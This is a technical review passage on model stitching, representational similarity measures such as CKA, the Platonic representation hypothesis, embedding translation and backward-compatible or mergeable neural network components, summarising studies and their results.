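A successful stitch may not show that the two networks represent pictures in the same way. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every ordered pair, joining each block of one to every block of the other. They expected high accuracy only where the two blocks were at similar depths, but late blocks also worked well when joined to much earlier positions in the other network.

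One explanation is that a late representation already contains the picture's class, and S passes this on in some form that the earlier layers can carry through. Another is that S finds artificial inputs that happen to make the receiving network answer correctly. Hernandez and colleagues tested the second explanation by measuring how far S's output was from the representation the receiving network normally gets. The distance was usually larger than for an S trained to match that representation, but not by enough to settle the question.

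The example of 2a − b shows how this can happen. Network B's front produces (b, a), and its readout is (−1, 2). For a = 3 and b = 1, direct matching gives an S that turns A's (3, 1) into (1, 3), which is what B's own front would produce. But S could also turn (a, b) into (b − 2a, 0), which is (−5, 0) here. The output is still −1×(−5) + 2×0 = 5, and this S gives the correct output for every a and b. If a and b are never negative, B's own front never produces a −5. Both versions of S give the same task loss, so the loss doesn't favor the first.

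Balogh and Jelasity (2024) showed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that this is a practical problem. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten small transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they looked for the layer of the same network that could best replace it after stitching, which should be the layer itself. It always was with direct matching, but with task-loss training it was the layer itself in only 64% of cases for the convolutional networks and 24% for the transformers.

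They also trained detectors to recognise representations unlike those a given layer normally receives. They concluded that training S on the task loss tends to produce such representations, even though an affine S is a very simple map.

A front that encodes nothing about images can still pass the usual test. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched both clustered random noise and models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. If each cluster of noise corresponds to one class, the stitching layer S only needs to map each cluster to activations that the classifier assigns to that class. They also stitched together classifiers with very different biases. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree that calling such networks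 similar is misleading.

Athanasiadis and colleagues trace the problem to invariances, which are changes in the input that don't change a network's representation. Network C was trained only on data with b = 1 and is invariant to b. An S that turns a into (a, 1) connects C's front to A's readout perfectly on such data, but the hybrid fails when b varies.

Their method looks for such cases in real networks. It starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels until A's front represents it almost exactly as it represents a real picture. S then trains on these images to make the hybrid treat each one as B does. If B is sensitive to differences that A ignores, S learns the wrong conversion, and the hybrid disagrees with B on real pictures. By this measure, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching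 experiments had suggested.

According to *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), close agreement between two representations limits the error after stitching, but low error does not imply close agreement. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out more generally in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations.

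This criticism matters less to a company that wants to replace an encoder than to a scientist. The company needs correct answers, and a working stitch is direct evidence that the repair took little work for the inputs tested. But an S that relies on unusual representations may fail on other inputs, and ordinary test data may not reveal this. Preparing S by final-feature matching, as Mai and colleagues did, should reduce the risk because it first trains the hybrid to behave like the original network.

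### Stitching language models

A language model has to predict every next word, so its later layers may need much more information from a representation than which class the input belongs to. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used affine maps to join smaller and larger models from the same family. They measured the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

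| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller front, larger back | Larger front, smaller back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every hybrid still predicted text, but none did better than the smaller model alone. The hybrid that joined the front of the smaller Gemma to the back of the larger one had a loss 39% higher than the larger Gemma's. These results are much less encouraging than those for image classifiers, even though both models in each pair came from the same family.

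The training method may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues used direct matching, with an extra term that encouraged the maps in the two directions to undo each other. They avoided the task loss because sending gradients through the back halves of the models would have taken more compute. In the vision models, direct matching left large errors in the final features, so a better-trained S might have done better here too.

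Converting the larger Gemma's representation to the smaller model's format and back raised the loss from 2.36 to 2.66. Squeezing the information into a shorter list of numbers therefore accounts for at most a modest part of the 3.28. Much of the rest probably reflects things the smaller model's front had not computed, or differences that an affine map cannot convert.

Chen and colleagues also moved sparse autoencoders from one model to another. A sparse autoencoder is an add-on that breaks a model's representation into many features that people can try to interpret, and training one takes a lot of computation. When they converted one from the smaller Gemma to the larger without retraining it, the unexplained share of the representation rose from 0.21 to 0.42. The converted autoencoder was more useful as a starting point for further training. With the Pythia models, this approach reached high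 quality with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, even after counting the computation for the stitching maps. This saving assumes that someone already has the first autoencoder.

Developers also have to find a good place to join the two networks. In *KLAS*, which covers work on Llama models, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) attach a simple readout to every layer and compare the two networks' predictions. Three vision transformers of different sizes offered 1,152 possible joins. A score based on these comparisons had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy later lost in stitching, so developers can reject most of the poor joins before training any S.

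Sanyal and colleagues applied the method to the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, with the smaller model in front. They fine-tuned the hybrids for ten passes on 60% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, and tested them on the rest. A hybrid with 2.6 billion weights scored 0.645 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A slightly larger hybrid, joined by a rule based only on the number of layers, scored 0.631. Choosing the join carefully helped a little, but they give no scores for the two original Llamas, so we don't know how much performance was still lost after fine-tuning. Sharing words with a reference answer is also only weak evidence that an answer is true.

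### The reported cost of repair

The studies report adaptation cost unevenly.

| Study | What they report about the cost | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lenc and Vedaldi | Linear S, trained on ImageNet pictures | 0–22 points of error |
| Bansal and colleagues | Linear S, with about 590,000 weights for a transformer | Up to 3 points between random starts, up to 5 between training methods |
| Balogh and Jelasity | 100 pictures for direct matching, then 30 passes through the data for task-loss training | Varies widely with the layers joined |
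| Mai and colleagues | Two-layer S, 14,260 pictures, up to 100 passes | None for most joins of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, about 6 points for late joins with CLIP in front |
| Chen and colleagues | Affine S, much cheaper than training a sparse autoencoder | 8–39% higher loss |
| Sanyal and colleagues | 16 hours on eight A40 graphics processors for a family of vision models | Unknown for Llama |

Making a swapped component function again takes little data and computing compared with training the original networks. The search for joins and 50 passes of fine-tuning together took 128 processor-hours (sixteen hours on eight processors). None of these accounts includes the labour of finding a method that works. Someone had to discover that final-feature matching works where task-loss training fails, and an engineer with an unfamiliar pair of networks may have to try several methods.

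The size of the residual loss also depends on what the hybrid is compared with. Bansal and colleagues compared their hybrids with the original network, which is reasonable when both networks have the same design and training data. For encoders as different as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, self-stitching is a fairer baseline because it accounts for what S learns by itself. A buyer deciding between repair and integration would also need a comparison with joint training, which neither Lee and colleagues report for GLM-5.2 nor Mai and colleagues for their hybrids.

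## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same internal representations?

A stitching layer needs to change less when the two networks already organise their inputs in the same way. If all good networks end up with the same structure and differ only by a simple map, such as a rotation, a component's dependence on its training partner should matter less as models improve. A simple conversion would then fit a new encoder to any language model. This convergence would lower the adaptation cost and the residual loss, but not necessarily the swap loss, since two networks with the same structure can still use different codes.

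### Measuring similarity with CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), now a standard way to compare two networks. An engineer runs the same inputs through both and records the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, the engineer computes

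CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. In effect it compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one network with how similar the same pair is in the other.

Rotating or reflecting either representation, reordering its units, or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some units more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because an index unaffected by any invertible linear map would be useless for wide layers. It would generally give the same score for all representations with at least as many units as test inputs.

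Networks A and B from the earlier example both compute 2a − b, but A's units carry (a, b) and B's carry (b, a). For the four inputs (a, b) = (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the matrices XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX each have 8 and 2 as their non-zero entries, in different positions. The squared entries of each matrix sum to 68, so CKA is 68/(√68 × √68) = 1. But connecting B's front to A's readout gives 2b − a, which has the wrong sign for all four inputs.

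The table compares three fronts with A's on the same inputs.

| What the front carries | CKA with A's front | Map needed before A's readout |
|---|---|---|
| (b, a) | 1.00 | Exchange the two units |
| (a, 10b) | 0.28 | Divide the second unit by 10 |
| a only | 0.97 | None exists |

The front with the lowest score is trivial to repair, while one that scores 0.97 has permanently lost b. Its score is high because a varies more than b over these inputs, and CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that in real networks, too, a version of CKA could differ considerably from similarity measured by stitching.

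### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learned enough from either would recover the same world behind them.

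Their explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They support this with a proof for an idealised world, in which certain training methods make the similarity of two observations x and x′ equal, up to a constant, to

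log [P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′))].

This measures how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict. If every picture and every sentence corresponds to exactly one event, pictures and sentences give the same value for any two events. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only when the observations lose no information, but a real caption leaves out most of what is in a picture.

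For evidence from real networks, they used a different score, mutual nearest-neighbour agreement. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten closest pictures in the vision model's representations and, for its caption, the ten closest captions in the language model's. The score is the share of these neighbours that match. Two vision models can be compared the same way using only pictures. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more.

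Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. That means fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance on a set of 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference. They also found that CLIP, trained on pictures with text, agreed less with language models after further training to classify ImageNet pictures, so specialising a component can evidently undo some of the convergence.

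### Re-tests of the hypothesis

Larger models can score higher on similarity just because they are larger. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that CKA between unrelated representations rises with the ratio of units to test inputs. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions so that they no longer matched, found the best score again, and repeated this many times. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores.

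After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They see this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

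Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the neighbour evidence. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, agreement between vision and language held steady. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. For instance, a vision model might put a car next to another in the same pose, and a language model might put it next to one of the same make.

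On ImageNet pictures with long captions, the CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its level between two vision models. With representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the full ranking of distances between inputs, the similarity was only 51–58% of the level between two vision models. Three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the CKA weight, so CKA was insensitive to most of the finer structure, much as it was insensitive to the loss of b in the example. Longer captions raised the similarity, but only up to about 100–250 words.

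Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. Their agreement with vision models levelled off on tests of knowledge and reasoning, though the trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

Two later papers defend parts of the hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared two representations by linking all the samples in each into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counting the links that the two trees shared. Agreement on these links generally rose with model capacity, even after the correction for size, but it weakened as the lengths of the links were required to match more closely. So the shared structure extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but the distances agree much less well.

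Caption quality may explain some of the levelling off. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models against a vision model. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with the vision model was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions that Huh and colleagues had used, and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. Skill at mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement. These results are for sets of 1,024 pictures, so they support convergence on broad categories but do not answer the finding about finer distinctions.

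For someone replacing one image encoder with another, agreement between two vision models matters more than agreement between a vision model and a language model. Herbst and colleagues found neighbour agreement of about 0.5 between models of the same kind, but just above 0.3 at best between separately trained vision and language models. The case for cheap replacement is therefore stronger than the dispute over the Platonic hypothesis might suggest. It is much less clear whether the cost will keep falling as models improve.

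### Relative representations

If two networks agree on the angles between inputs, engineers can describe each input by those angles and ignore the networks' own codes. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, did this with a fixed set of example inputs called anchors. If e(x) is a network's representation of input x, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the relative representation is

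r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k))].

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all of a network's representations together leaves these cosines unchanged.

For the input a = 3, b = 1, with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), networks A and B both give the relative representation (0.95, 0.32), because swapping the units changes the input and the anchors in the same way. The front that outputs (a, 10b) gives (0.29, 0.96). The method therefore handles reordered units but not units scaled by different amounts, although an ordinary stitching layer could correct either difference.

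Moschella and colleagues tested swaps between four pretrained text encoders. They trained a classifier on one encoder's output, then connected it to another encoder without further training. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error and have a maximum of 100.

| Task | Ordinary, own encoder | Ordinary, swapped | Relative, own encoder | Relative, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
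| TREC (types of question) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| DBpedia (types of encyclopedia entry) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Amazon reviews, two classes | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Amazon reviews, fine-grained | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

The method removed most of the swap loss in three of the four tasks, though in every task the relative classifier still scored at least 12 points lower than it did with its own encoder. The DBpedia results varied widely. Relative representations lowered accuracy slightly even before any swap.

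The method also worked across languages when the anchors were translations of the same reviews. A classifier trained only on English scored 90.1 on English reviews, 82.8 on Spanish ones and 65.7 on Japanese ones, using a separate encoder for each language. Swapping image encoders worked less well, lowering ImageNet scores from 73–82 to 31–62.

The method doesn't require training a converter, and the encoders' owners can keep their weights secret as long as they encode the anchors. But the classifier must be trained on relative representations, so the method can't fix an existing system whose classifier was trained on ordinary ones.

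### Translating embeddings without matching examples

Search systems often store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. Embeddings from different models are usually incompatible. Fitting a converter between two models is easy when both have encoded the same texts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do it without any matching texts in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, using a method called vec2vec.

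Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec a million embeddings from each of two models, made from different texts. It learns to convert both sets into a common space and from there into either model's format. A second network tries to tell converted embeddings from real ones, while the converter trains to make them indistinguishable. This training alone could match the overall distribution of embeddings while assigning the wrong meaning to each text, so they also penalised conversions that did not return to the original embedding when reversed, or that changed the similarities between pairs of texts.

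A conversion counted as correct if the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target format came from the same text. Conversions between models built on different underlying networks passed this test for 82–100% of texts. Three of the models were built on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and their embeddings passed at least 99% of the time without any conversion. Their shared starting point had kept their embeddings compatible through separate further training.

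Results were much less reliable outside the training material. On medical records, the accuracy of conversions between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy for conversions to and from CLIP ranged from almost zero to 72%. Training was also unstable. For one pair of unrelated models, only three of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Successful runs usually took between one and seven days on a graphics processor.

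Some of the data and computation vec2vec needed was due to its training method. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses a simpler procedure. It finds clusters in each set of embeddings, matches them across sets by their similarities to other clusters in the same set, then fits a nearly pure rotation and refines it. Dar reports accuracy equal to or better than vec2vec's, using 60,000 samples instead of two million and running on an ordinary processor. The success of a linear map close to a rotation is strong evidence that these text models share a geometry, including approximate distances. Developers also train all of them for the same purpose, to place texts with similar meanings close together.

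A supplier that shares only embeddings may reveal more than it intends, because others can translate them without its help. Jha and colleagues converted embeddings of company emails from one model's format to another's, then used an existing method to reconstruct text from them. For some pairs of models, another AI judged that the reconstructed text revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails.

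### Why similar geometry is not enough for a swap

In Herbst and colleagues' results, separately trained vision and language models agreed on neighbours more than the two halves of CLIP or SigLIP 2 did, even though developers had trained those halves together on pictures and text. But the separately trained models still need a converter before a user can compare a caption with a picture. CLIP allows the comparison directly because joint training gave its two halves a common code.

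A converter can also preserve much of the geometry and still perform poorly. Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to convert captions from a text-only model into CLIP's format, then searched 5,000 pictures for the one each caption described. The right picture was among the first 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP encoded the captions itself. The converter's result is far better than chance, and impressive given that it was trained only on text, but few buyers would accept it as a replacement for CLIP's own text encoder.

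According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two representations are functionally similar for a task only if a good stitching layer exists in each direction. If one network has discarded information that the other keeps, stitching from the first to the second is likely to fail. A buyer only needs stitching to work from the new front to the old back. A symmetric score such as CKA cannot be used to tell which direction will work.

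Finished embeddings are also an easier case than activations from the middle of a network. A search system only compares embeddings with one another, so a small conversion error may leave the ranking of documents unchanged. In the middle of a language model, the error can grow in later layers, which may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' stitched models predicted text less well than the originals.

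## Can components be trained to be interchangeable, and what does that cost?

Stitching layers and converters repair a mismatch after training. Developers can also try to prevent it by training a component to work with partners other than its own. Dropout does something similar for units within one network, but these components belong to different networks and possibly to different companies.

### Two classifiers with exchangeable parts

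In *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2021) trained two ResNet-56 image classifiers, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on STL-10, a similar dataset that shares nine of its ten classes. They split each network after the second of its three stages into a feature extractor (f in the earlier notation) and a head (h). After training, they joined each extractor to the other network's head without fine-tuning. They tested each hybrid on the dataset its extractor was trained on, using only the nine shared classes, and averaged the two scores.

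They tried three ways of making the parts compatible. The simplest was to start both networks from identical random weights. Another was to give both networks an extra task, predicting whether a picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. For network t, the loss on a picture x with label y becomes roughly

ℓ(h_t(f_t(x)), y) + ℓ(s(f_t(x_r)), r),

where x_r is the picture turned by the angle r, and s is an extra head with the same weights for both networks. Because both extractors feed s, each has to present its features in a form that s can use. The third method also used a shared extra head, but trained it to tell the nine common classes apart.

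| Training | Accuracy after the exchange |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10.6% |
| Identical starting weights | 25.1% |
| Shared rotation head | 50.1% |
| Shared head for the common classes | 65.8% |
| All three methods | 76.7% |
| Upper bound: ordinary networks, no exchange | 85.6% |

Hybrids of independently trained networks did no better than chance. With all three methods, the hybrids came within nine points of the upper bound, and the original networks lost no accuracy on their own tasks, where they scored 86.3%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the difference between the tasks, since a head fitted to STL-10 is not ideal for CIFAR-10. When both networks learned CIFAR-10, any two of the methods together brought the hybrids within 1.1 points of the upper bound.

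Compatibility was harder to achieve when the two networks started from different pretrained weights. The shared rotation head gave only 19.7% instead of 50.1%, and the head for common classes gave 52.3% instead of 65.8%. Starting both networks from the same pretrained weights gave 74.3% on its own and 82.7% with the common-classes head. These results are discouraging for two companies that have already pretrained their models separately. But the networks do not have to train at the same time. Gygli and colleagues reached 72.7% by training one network first, freezing its extra heads, and then training the second network from the same starting weights with those frozen heads.

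The correlation between the two extractors' features predicted the hybrids' performance poorly. It was 0.38 with the rotation task and 0.19 with the common classes, although the common classes gave much better hybrids.

Some of the conditions for these results are easy to overlook. The networks rescale their activations using averages. One combination of methods reached only 32.4% accuracy with the averages saved from training, so Gygli and colleagues recalculated the averages from each batch of test pictures. The common-classes method also needed a large overlap between the tasks, and its accuracy was below 60% with six or fewer shared classes.

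In another experiment, they trained extractors of three different designs with one head on five classes of CIFAR-10. They then added the other five classes and retrained only the head, attached to one of the extractors. The new head scored 91.7% and 91.6% with the other two extractors, which had not been trained on the new classes. Ordinary networks of those two designs scored 94.6% and 93.3%, but the designs had to be changed so that every extractor would fit the same head, and with those changes ordinary training reached only about 92.7%. For the first of the two designs, these changes lowered accuracy more than swapping the extractors did.

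### Keeping an old index usable

Search systems have this problem whenever they upgrade to a new model, because its embeddings do not match those already stored in the index. The usual remedy is to run the new model on every stored item, which is called backfilling.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, trained the new model so that it could search the old index directly. The old model had learned by classifying faces, and they kept its classifier, the final layer that turns an embedding into a name. The new model's loss is

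L(new classifier, new model) + λ·L(old classifier, new model),

with the old classifier frozen. The second term is low only if the old classifier can read the new embeddings, and λ sets how much this counts.

They tested this on face search, with an old model trained on half the people in a collection and new models trained on all of them. The old model found the right person for 59.3% of queries. On the old model's index, a new model trained independently scored 0.0%, and the best compatible model scored 70.7%. Backfilling with the independent model would have given 76.9%, so the compatible model achieved about 65% of the possible improvement without re-encoding the stored pictures. When the compatible model encoded those pictures too, it reached 74.4%, still 2.5 points below the independent model.

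The method was also fragile. Adding a ReLU to the new model's output cut the score on the old index to 17.7%, probably because the new embeddings could no longer contain negative numbers. One change in the form of the training loss left the new model worse than the old one.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) note in *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* that models trained for compatibility often perform worse than models trained independently. One reason is that the new model has to imitate the old embeddings, which may be bad. In *Learning Along the Arrow of Time*, Bui, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by holding the new model less closely to embeddings about which the old model was uncertain. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the new model's own accuracy stayed within half a per cent of an unconstrained model's. In searches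 of the old index, the first result improved by 94% of the possible amount when only the network's design changed, but by 32% when the new model had also learned 50 new classes. Measured over the whole ranking, the figures were 56% and 15%.

Recent work often leaves the new model unchanged and trains a small adapter to convert its queries into the old format. Byun (2026), in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, did this for upgrades from CLIP to much larger models. When the new model was GME, the right caption came first for 74.1% of pictures with the adapter, compared with 69.8% for CLIP and 83.2% after full re-encoding. Training the adapter took one to two hours on eight A100 processors. The adapter needs only embeddings, so a buyer could use it with a model whose weights are secret.

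An adapter cannot restore information that the old model left out of the index. On searches for scanned documents and tables, CLIP scored 28.3, GME with the adapter 45.4, and GME after re-encoding 89.4. To check whether the adapter itself was causing the loss, Byun passed both the queries and the stored items through it in a different upgrade. The result was within 0.3 points of the new model's. With the old index, the result was 4.5 points below the new model's.

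Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, are more sceptical about adapters. They tested five kinds on text and code search and found that almost all served users worse than keeping the old model. The exception was an upgrade between two models of the same family, where the gain was too small to matter. The size of the upgrade probably explains part of the disagreement. In one typical case, the old model had 94.7% of the new one's recall, and the best adapter retained only 64%. CLIP had 84% of GME's score, so Byun's adapter needed a smaller share of the new model's score to beat the old model.

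Zhao and colleagues also argue that reusing an index only postpones re-encoding, because a company that wants to retire the old index must eventually re-encode every document. One good method retrieves candidates from the old index, then encodes and ranks them with the new model as queries arrive. In the same typical case, this method came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after re-encoding 26% of the documents.

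If the company accepts one round of re-encoding, it may lose very little accuracy. *RELAY* trains the query encoder first, so that search improves before re-encoding begins. *RELAY* (2026) reports final accuracy within one percentage point of joint training.

### Language models assembled from separate experts

Some language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together.

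In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed a version for organisations that cannot share their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model, which has seven billion weights, and adds a second expert, initially a copy of the public one. The owner trains this expert on private text, along with a row of numbers that determines when the router uses it, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Combining the results means placing the experts side by side and stacking the rows.

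This is possible because the private experts, which never trained together, each learned to work with the same frozen public expert and attention layers. A combination of four experts averaged 38.8 over 24 tests without this coordinated training and 46.7 with it. Further tuning of the router, on public text only, raised the higher average to 47.8.

The comparison with joint training depends on whether computation or data is held equal. A model trained jointly with the same amount of computation used only half the data and scored 46.3. With all the data and twice the computation, joint training scored 51.5. The gap was larger on programming, at 17.3 against 27.0. The experiment simulated the separate owners, so it did not test whether real organisations could coordinate this well.

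Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, where a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. A fully frozen anchor was too restrictive for these stages. An expert for tool use had to learn new tokens that mark a function call, and it scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 once the layers that read and write tokens could change. They therefore unfroze more of the shared layers at each stage and averaged the different versions at the end.

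The combined model had experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety, and scored 49.1 overall. A single model retrained on everything scored 50.5. The two differed more in particular areas, with the combined model better on safety (94.0 against 90.4) but much worse on programming (49.9 against 59.6). The combined model's chat score was 38.7, down from 48.9 for the starting model, though retraining also lowered this score, to 43.2.

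Morrison and colleagues then replaced the programming expert with a better one, keeping the other experts fixed. The programming score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score changed by more than two points. The swap required retraining the router, which takes only about 5% of the instruction data. This is about as close as current language models come to having interchangeable parts, although one research team made all the experts.

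A shared starting point may not be enough if the experts then specialise too far. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) describes models that were easier to merge when each had trained on a mixture of objectives instead of one. Morrison and colleagues likewise had to mix general instruction data into every expert's training. Without it, the mathematics expert's overall score was 25.8 instead of 36.8. So the owners may need to agree on some of the training data too.

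### Interfaces in engineering and in neural networks

Engineers often specify an interface before anyone makes the parts. Once the makers of bolts and nuts agree on a diameter and a thread, they don't need to talk to each other. Gygli and colleagues hope AI development will become more like car manufacturing in this way, with designers choosing from a stock of compatible parts.

The interface standard in these experiments is itself a trained object, such as a frozen head, an old classifier or a public model, because nobody has written down what each number in a representation should mean. Unlike a bolt maker, who can read the standard and check a bolt with a gauge, a developer can find out whether a new part conforms only by running it with that object or with embeddings that came from it, so someone has to provide access to one of them.

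| Method | What is fixed in advance | Who does the extra work | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gygli and colleagues | Place of the cut, size of the layer, extra heads, preferably starting weights | Every developer, during training (the rotation task doubles the computation) | 9 points across two datasets, about 1 within one |
| Shen and colleagues | The old classifier | Developer of the new model | 6 points before re-encoding, 2.5 after |
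| Byun | The old index | Whoever runs the search system | 9 points for finding captions and 14 for finding pictures before re-encoding, none after |
| Shi and colleagues | The public model, including its attention layers | A sponsor trains the public model, and each owner trains an expert | 4 points against joint training on all the data |
| Morrison and colleagues | The starting model and much of the training recipe | The same, plus someone to average the shared layers | 1.4 points overall, 10 on programming |

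One team may do the work of keeping a component compatible while other teams benefit. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a company where every new version of an embedding forced other teams to retrain the models that used it, so migrations could take months or even quarters. The embedding's producers now also supply a version converted to the old format by a linear map. Tests with users showed no loss of quality, and the other teams no longer always have to retrain.

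Fixed interfaces also become less effective as models are updated. Shen and colleagues trained a third model to be compatible with the second, which they had made compatible with the first. The third could still search the first model's index and found the right person for 36.1% of queries. This was better than the first model's own 22.6% but worse than the second model's 39.0%, even though the third was the best model. Bui and colleagues found that with several earlier methods, compatibility declined quickly over five successive versions.

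For separately trained experts, the anchor (the model they all start from) is the hardest part to replace. Adding an expert takes about the same amount of training however many there are already, whereas retraining a single model takes more with each subject added. But to switch to a better starting model, developers currently have to retrain every expert built on the old one.

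## Do whole models that exchange text also become dependent on each other?

Companies mostly buy AI as a service. They send text or a software call to a model on the supplier's computers and get text back, without handling the model's internal representations. The dependence between components discussed so far comes from one network reading another's activations. If models that exchange text also become fitted to their partners, the argument about trade extends to the market for services. Otherwise, a buyer can replace one service with another fairly freely, and the argument applies only inside each supplier's own system.

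Exchanging text should limit this dependence somewhat, because separately trained language models have all learned from text that people wrote for each other. But a common language does not determine which messages a partner will send, in what format, or at what stage of a job.

### When a better model makes the system worse

A component's value can depend on the system around it even without joint training. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied systems in which one model takes another's finished predictions as input. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if the updated model does better on its own test but a model that uses its output does worse, even after retraining.

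Let v be the upstream model and R(v) the expected loss of the downstream model trained on its output. R* is the lowest loss that any system could reach. R_any(v) is the loss with the best conceivable downstream model for v's output, and R_design(v) is the loss with the best one that the chosen design allows. Then

R(v) − R* = [R_any(v) − R*] + [R_design(v) − R_any(v)] + [R(v) − R_design(v)].

The three brackets are called upstream error, approximation error and estimation error. Upstream error rises if the new v loses information that the downstream task needs. Approximation error rises if only a more complicated downstream model could exploit the better output, and estimation error rises if exploiting it takes more training data than the engineers have.

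A system with two upstream models can also have compatibility error. This happens when an update removes an error that the other model's error used to cancel, as in the earlier example of network D. It also happens when the updated model starts making the same predictions as the other one, so the system no longer gets a second, different prediction.

Wu and colleagues looked for such cases in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. The first network estimates how far each point shifts between the two images, which gives the point's distance, and separate detectors use the result. Training this network with a different loss cut its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. The table shows the detectors' average precision, where higher is better.

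| Detector | With the original network | With the improved network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
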